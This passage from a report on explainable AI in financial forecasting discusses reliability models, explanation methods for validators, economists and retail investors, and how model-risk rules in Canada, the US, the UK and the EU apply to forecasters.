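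Managers may also accept an explanation because it supports a view they already hold. The CFA Institute warns about this overreliance and describes an alternative, evaluative AI, in which the system gives evidence for and against several possibilities and leaves the choice to the person. A simpler safeguard would be for managers to write down their view before opening the explanation.

Wilson, who also wrote the CFA report, argues in *Explaining the unexplainable* for keeping a human in the loop. But a manager who overrides forecasts can make the results worse. Cau and colleagues' participants would have done so if the forecasts had been right 71% of the time. The firm should record each override and compare its result with what the model alone would have achieved.

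### A forecaster, a reliability estimate and explicit rules

*Towards Explainable and Reliable AI in Finance* (Isufaj, Mollá and Prendinger, 2025) proposes combining a model that forecasts the direction of the price, a second model that estimates whether that forecast is reliable, and explicit trading rules for accepting or rejecting it. The two models follow meta-labelling, which López de Prado described in 2018.

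The forecaster was Chronos, a large pretrained time-series network that Isufaj and colleagues trained further on 20 large US stocks. They trained the reliability model, a network with convolutional and transformer layers, on Chronos's past predictions. They then tested the two models together on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. In the table, precision is the share of the system's calls that were right, and recall is the share of actual rises or falls that it called.

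| | Rises: precision | Rises: recall | Falls: precision | Falls: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster alone | 55% | 52% | 32% | 46% |
| With the reliability model | 70% | 7% | 83% | 4% |

The reliability model improved accuracy by rejecting all but a few forecasts. For falls, the system acted on only 2% of forecasts. Isufaj and colleagues do not report how many forecasts the 83% is based on, and five correct out of six would give the same figure.

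The forecaster was also weak on its own. Its accuracy, precision and recall imply that the price rose in about 60% of the test cases, so always predicting a rise would have been right more often than the forecaster was when it predicted one. The 70% precision with the reliability model beats that simple strategy, but a trader would need to know whether so few trades could earn enough to cover the cost of running the system.

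Isufaj and colleagues sketch the rule layer but do not test it. One rule identifies days when the price fell sharply and then recovered. It requires a 90-day low, unusually heavy trading and a close near the top of the day's range, and it sets some conditions on the size and shape of the move. A trader can check every condition against the chart. Isufaj and colleagues suggest that the layer could also explain a rejection, for instance by stating that volatility had exceeded a safe limit.

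These reasons explain why the system accepted or rejected a forecast, but not why the forecasting network made it. The reliability model is also a neural network, so its score needs explaining too. A complete system would add feature scores for both networks.

The example forecaster can show how the parts would work together. Suppose a risk manager must act if volatility is going to be 25 or higher. A rule could let the system proceed automatically only when the whole error band lies on one side of 25:

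| | Calm day | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 16 | 30 |
| Error band from similar days | 13 to 19 | 23 to 37 |
| Decision under the rule | No action | Send to a person |
| Main reason for the forecast | Ordinary conditions | Turbulence and heavy trading together |
| Useful check | None needed | Forecast with normal volume: 24 |

The person reviewing today's case gets a reason for the review and a specific figure to check. The likely misuse is treating every accepted forecast as safe. If the market changes, the reliability model and the error bands will both be based on outdated errors, so the firm also needs to monitor how often accepted forecasts turn out wrong.

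### Risk validators and auditors

A risk validator decides whether a bank may use a model, and under what limits. The validator needs evidence about the whole range of conditions in which the model will operate. This can include errors in calm and turbulent periods, effect curves, a comparison with a simple formula, and tests on extreme but possible inputs. The CFA Institute likewise emphasises scenario analysis and stress tests for risk teams.

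For instance, with *d* at 30 and *m* at 20, raising volume from 1.4 to 1.6 times normal moves the example forecast from 24 to 30. A small error in the volume data could cause a large error in the forecast. The validator might approve the model only if it displays a warning whenever volume is close to 1.5 times normal. Today's feature scores would not have revealed this weakness, because today's volume is well above that threshold.

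Validators have reason to be cautious about treating a SHAP chart as proof that the bank understands the model. In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) warn that explanations may misrepresent the model, change sharply after small changes in the inputs, or fail to hold beyond the cases on which they were computed. There is also no accepted measure for deciding whether an explanation is correct and complete.

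In *Explainable AI Methods in Finance*, a talk for practitioners, Bianchi (2025) says that risk committees reject models because nobody can explain them, even when the models beat the alternatives in backtests. Bianchi argues for this claim in the slides but gives no data. A committee may also have good reason to distrust a backtest, so a rejection does not show that a better explanation would have changed its decision.

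An auditor checks whether the bank followed a sound process, which requires a record that lets someone else reproduce the explanation. The record should include the input data, the model version, the explanation method, its baseline and any random seed. If it doesn't name the method, an auditor could mistake a difference between methods for a contradiction.

### Central-bank economists

A central bank economist decides how much weight to give a forecast in a briefing for policymakers. Machine learning is spreading in this work, according to a BIS report described in A&O Shearman's *BIS publishes report on the use of AI for policy purposes* (2025). Components and historical precedents work well together here because the components connect the forecast to ideas such as slack and expectations, and the precedents let the economist judge whether past episodes resemble the present.

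The economist should also show a simple benchmark and at least one other model design. If two equally accurate designs attribute a rise in inflation to different causes, the economist should state this in the briefing. Shapley regressions, the last step of Buckmann and Joseph's workflow, can be used to check whether each input's contributions have matched past outcomes. The economist should also keep earlier explanations so that policymakers can see when retraining has changed the explanation for the same period.

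The most serious misuse of feature contributions is to base policy advice on them, because they do not identify causes. An economist who needs to know the effect of a rate cut should use a model designed to estimate causal effects, and use the forecaster only for the expected path of inflation.

### Retail investors

A retail investor decides whether to accept a recommendation and how much money to risk, so an explanation should first give the forecast in terms of money. For example, if volatility stays at 30%, a $10,000 investment will typically move by about $870 in a month, compared with about $460 at 16%. The explanation should then include how often similar forecasts have been wrong.

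A single counterfactual may be enough to explain a recommendation, such as "we would have suggested holding more stocks if trading had been normal". Pérez-Cruz and colleagues consider counterfactuals more suitable for ordinary customers than technical explanations, and cite a theory that people can follow only about seven rules at once. The closest evidence on ordinary customers comes from the beginners in Cau and colleagues' experiment. Given those results, a company has reason to test feature scores and rules on its customers before using them, especially alongside low-confidence forecasts.

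A company could misuse explanations to make a recommendation more persuasive without making it more reliable. Isufaj and colleagues show how convincing such text can look. They gave ChatGPT 5 Thinking a 90-day Bitcoin chart and asked for a seven-day forecast with reasons. The answer described support levels and a continuing upward trend, and gave $112,000 to $113,000 as the most likely price. The price ended near $117,000, outside the ranges for all three scenarios in the answer. Isufaj and colleagues count the forecast as correct because the price went up. A customer reading the detailed reasons could not have known from them how often such forecasts succeed.

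### Whether the rules cover forecasters

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed the model-risk guidelines of five countries and found that few mention explainability directly. Most require it indirectly, because institutions must document how a model works, test its assumptions and tell users about its limitations. Canada and the United States have since published new versions, both broad enough to cover price, volatility and economic forecasters.

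OSFI, which supervises Canada's federally regulated banks, insurers and trust companies, will bring *Guideline E-23* into effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline defines a model as a method that processes input data to generate results. It applies whatever the model's source or purpose, according to the law firm Torys' summary, *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23 for AI governance* (2025). How much explanation a model needs depends on factors such as its use, its autonomy and its possible effects on customers, so an institution can ask for less explanation of a minor sales forecast than of a volatility model that sets trading limits. The final text covers explainability in more detail than the draft because, OSFI says, institutions asked for more guidance.

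The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators, replaced the 2011 framework. It covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. A neural volatility forecaster fits that description. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Failing to follow it will not in itself lead to supervisory criticism, but regulators can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

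Under the American guidance, models need less explanation than many discussions of black boxes imply. It mentions interpretability measures and comparison with other models as practical ways to check a model's design. It excludes generative and agentic AI, so it does not cover a language model that forecasts inflation and generates reasons for its forecasts. The footnote containing this exclusion does not define generative AI, so it is not entirely clear whether the exclusion applies to pretrained forecasters that generate possible future paths. According to KPMG's *Model risk management*, the agencies plan to request information about AI models, including the excluded types.

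Older descriptions of the American rules are out of date. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the withdrawn documents, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models and the handbook booklet that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite on explainability.

Under the UK Prudential Regulation Authority's 2023 principles, poor explainability adds to a model's complexity, which is a reason for closer oversight. Banks should also tell users about a model's strengths and limitations. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say that guidelines of this kind usually focus on models for calculating regulatory capital, the funds a bank must hold against losses. They therefore apply more clearly to a volatility forecaster that feeds into a market-risk calculation than to a forecaster that helps a trader choose stocks.

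The best-known EU provisions mainly concern decisions about people. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation limits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and the EU AI Act has related provisions. Loan refusals are the usual financial example, and the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for them. Isufaj and colleagues cite the two EU laws as a reason to build rules into trading systems, but a forecast that the S&P 500 will fall is not a decision about a particular person. The provider of a robo-adviser that automatically moves a customer's savings would have a stronger reason to consider Article 22.

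Model-risk guidelines apply only to the institutions that a supervisor oversees, so the Canadian and American documents do not govern a central bank's own inflation model or a forecaster that an independent hedge fund uses for its own trades. Those users need internal standards.

### Proposals for complex models

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recommend using several explanation methods, because different users need different information and each method has weaknesses. They also recommend stricter standards for uses that could cause more harm. Many institutions would first have to learn more about the AI they already use. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, about half the firms said they only partly understood their AI technologies, because these relied on models from other companies. Feature importance and SHAP were the most common explanation methods.

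Their most consequential proposal is to allow some models that fall slightly short of explainability standards if they perform clearly better than simpler ones. An institution using such a model would have to test its stability, monitor its outputs and keep people in charge, and might also need an automatic cut-off for extreme conditions. If the model calculates capital, supervisors could restrict the types of risk it covers or set a stricter minimum for the result.

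Few of the volatility networks described earlier would qualify for such an exception, because most beat a HAR formula only slightly, if at all. A supervisor could reasonably tell a bank with results like these to use the formula instead.
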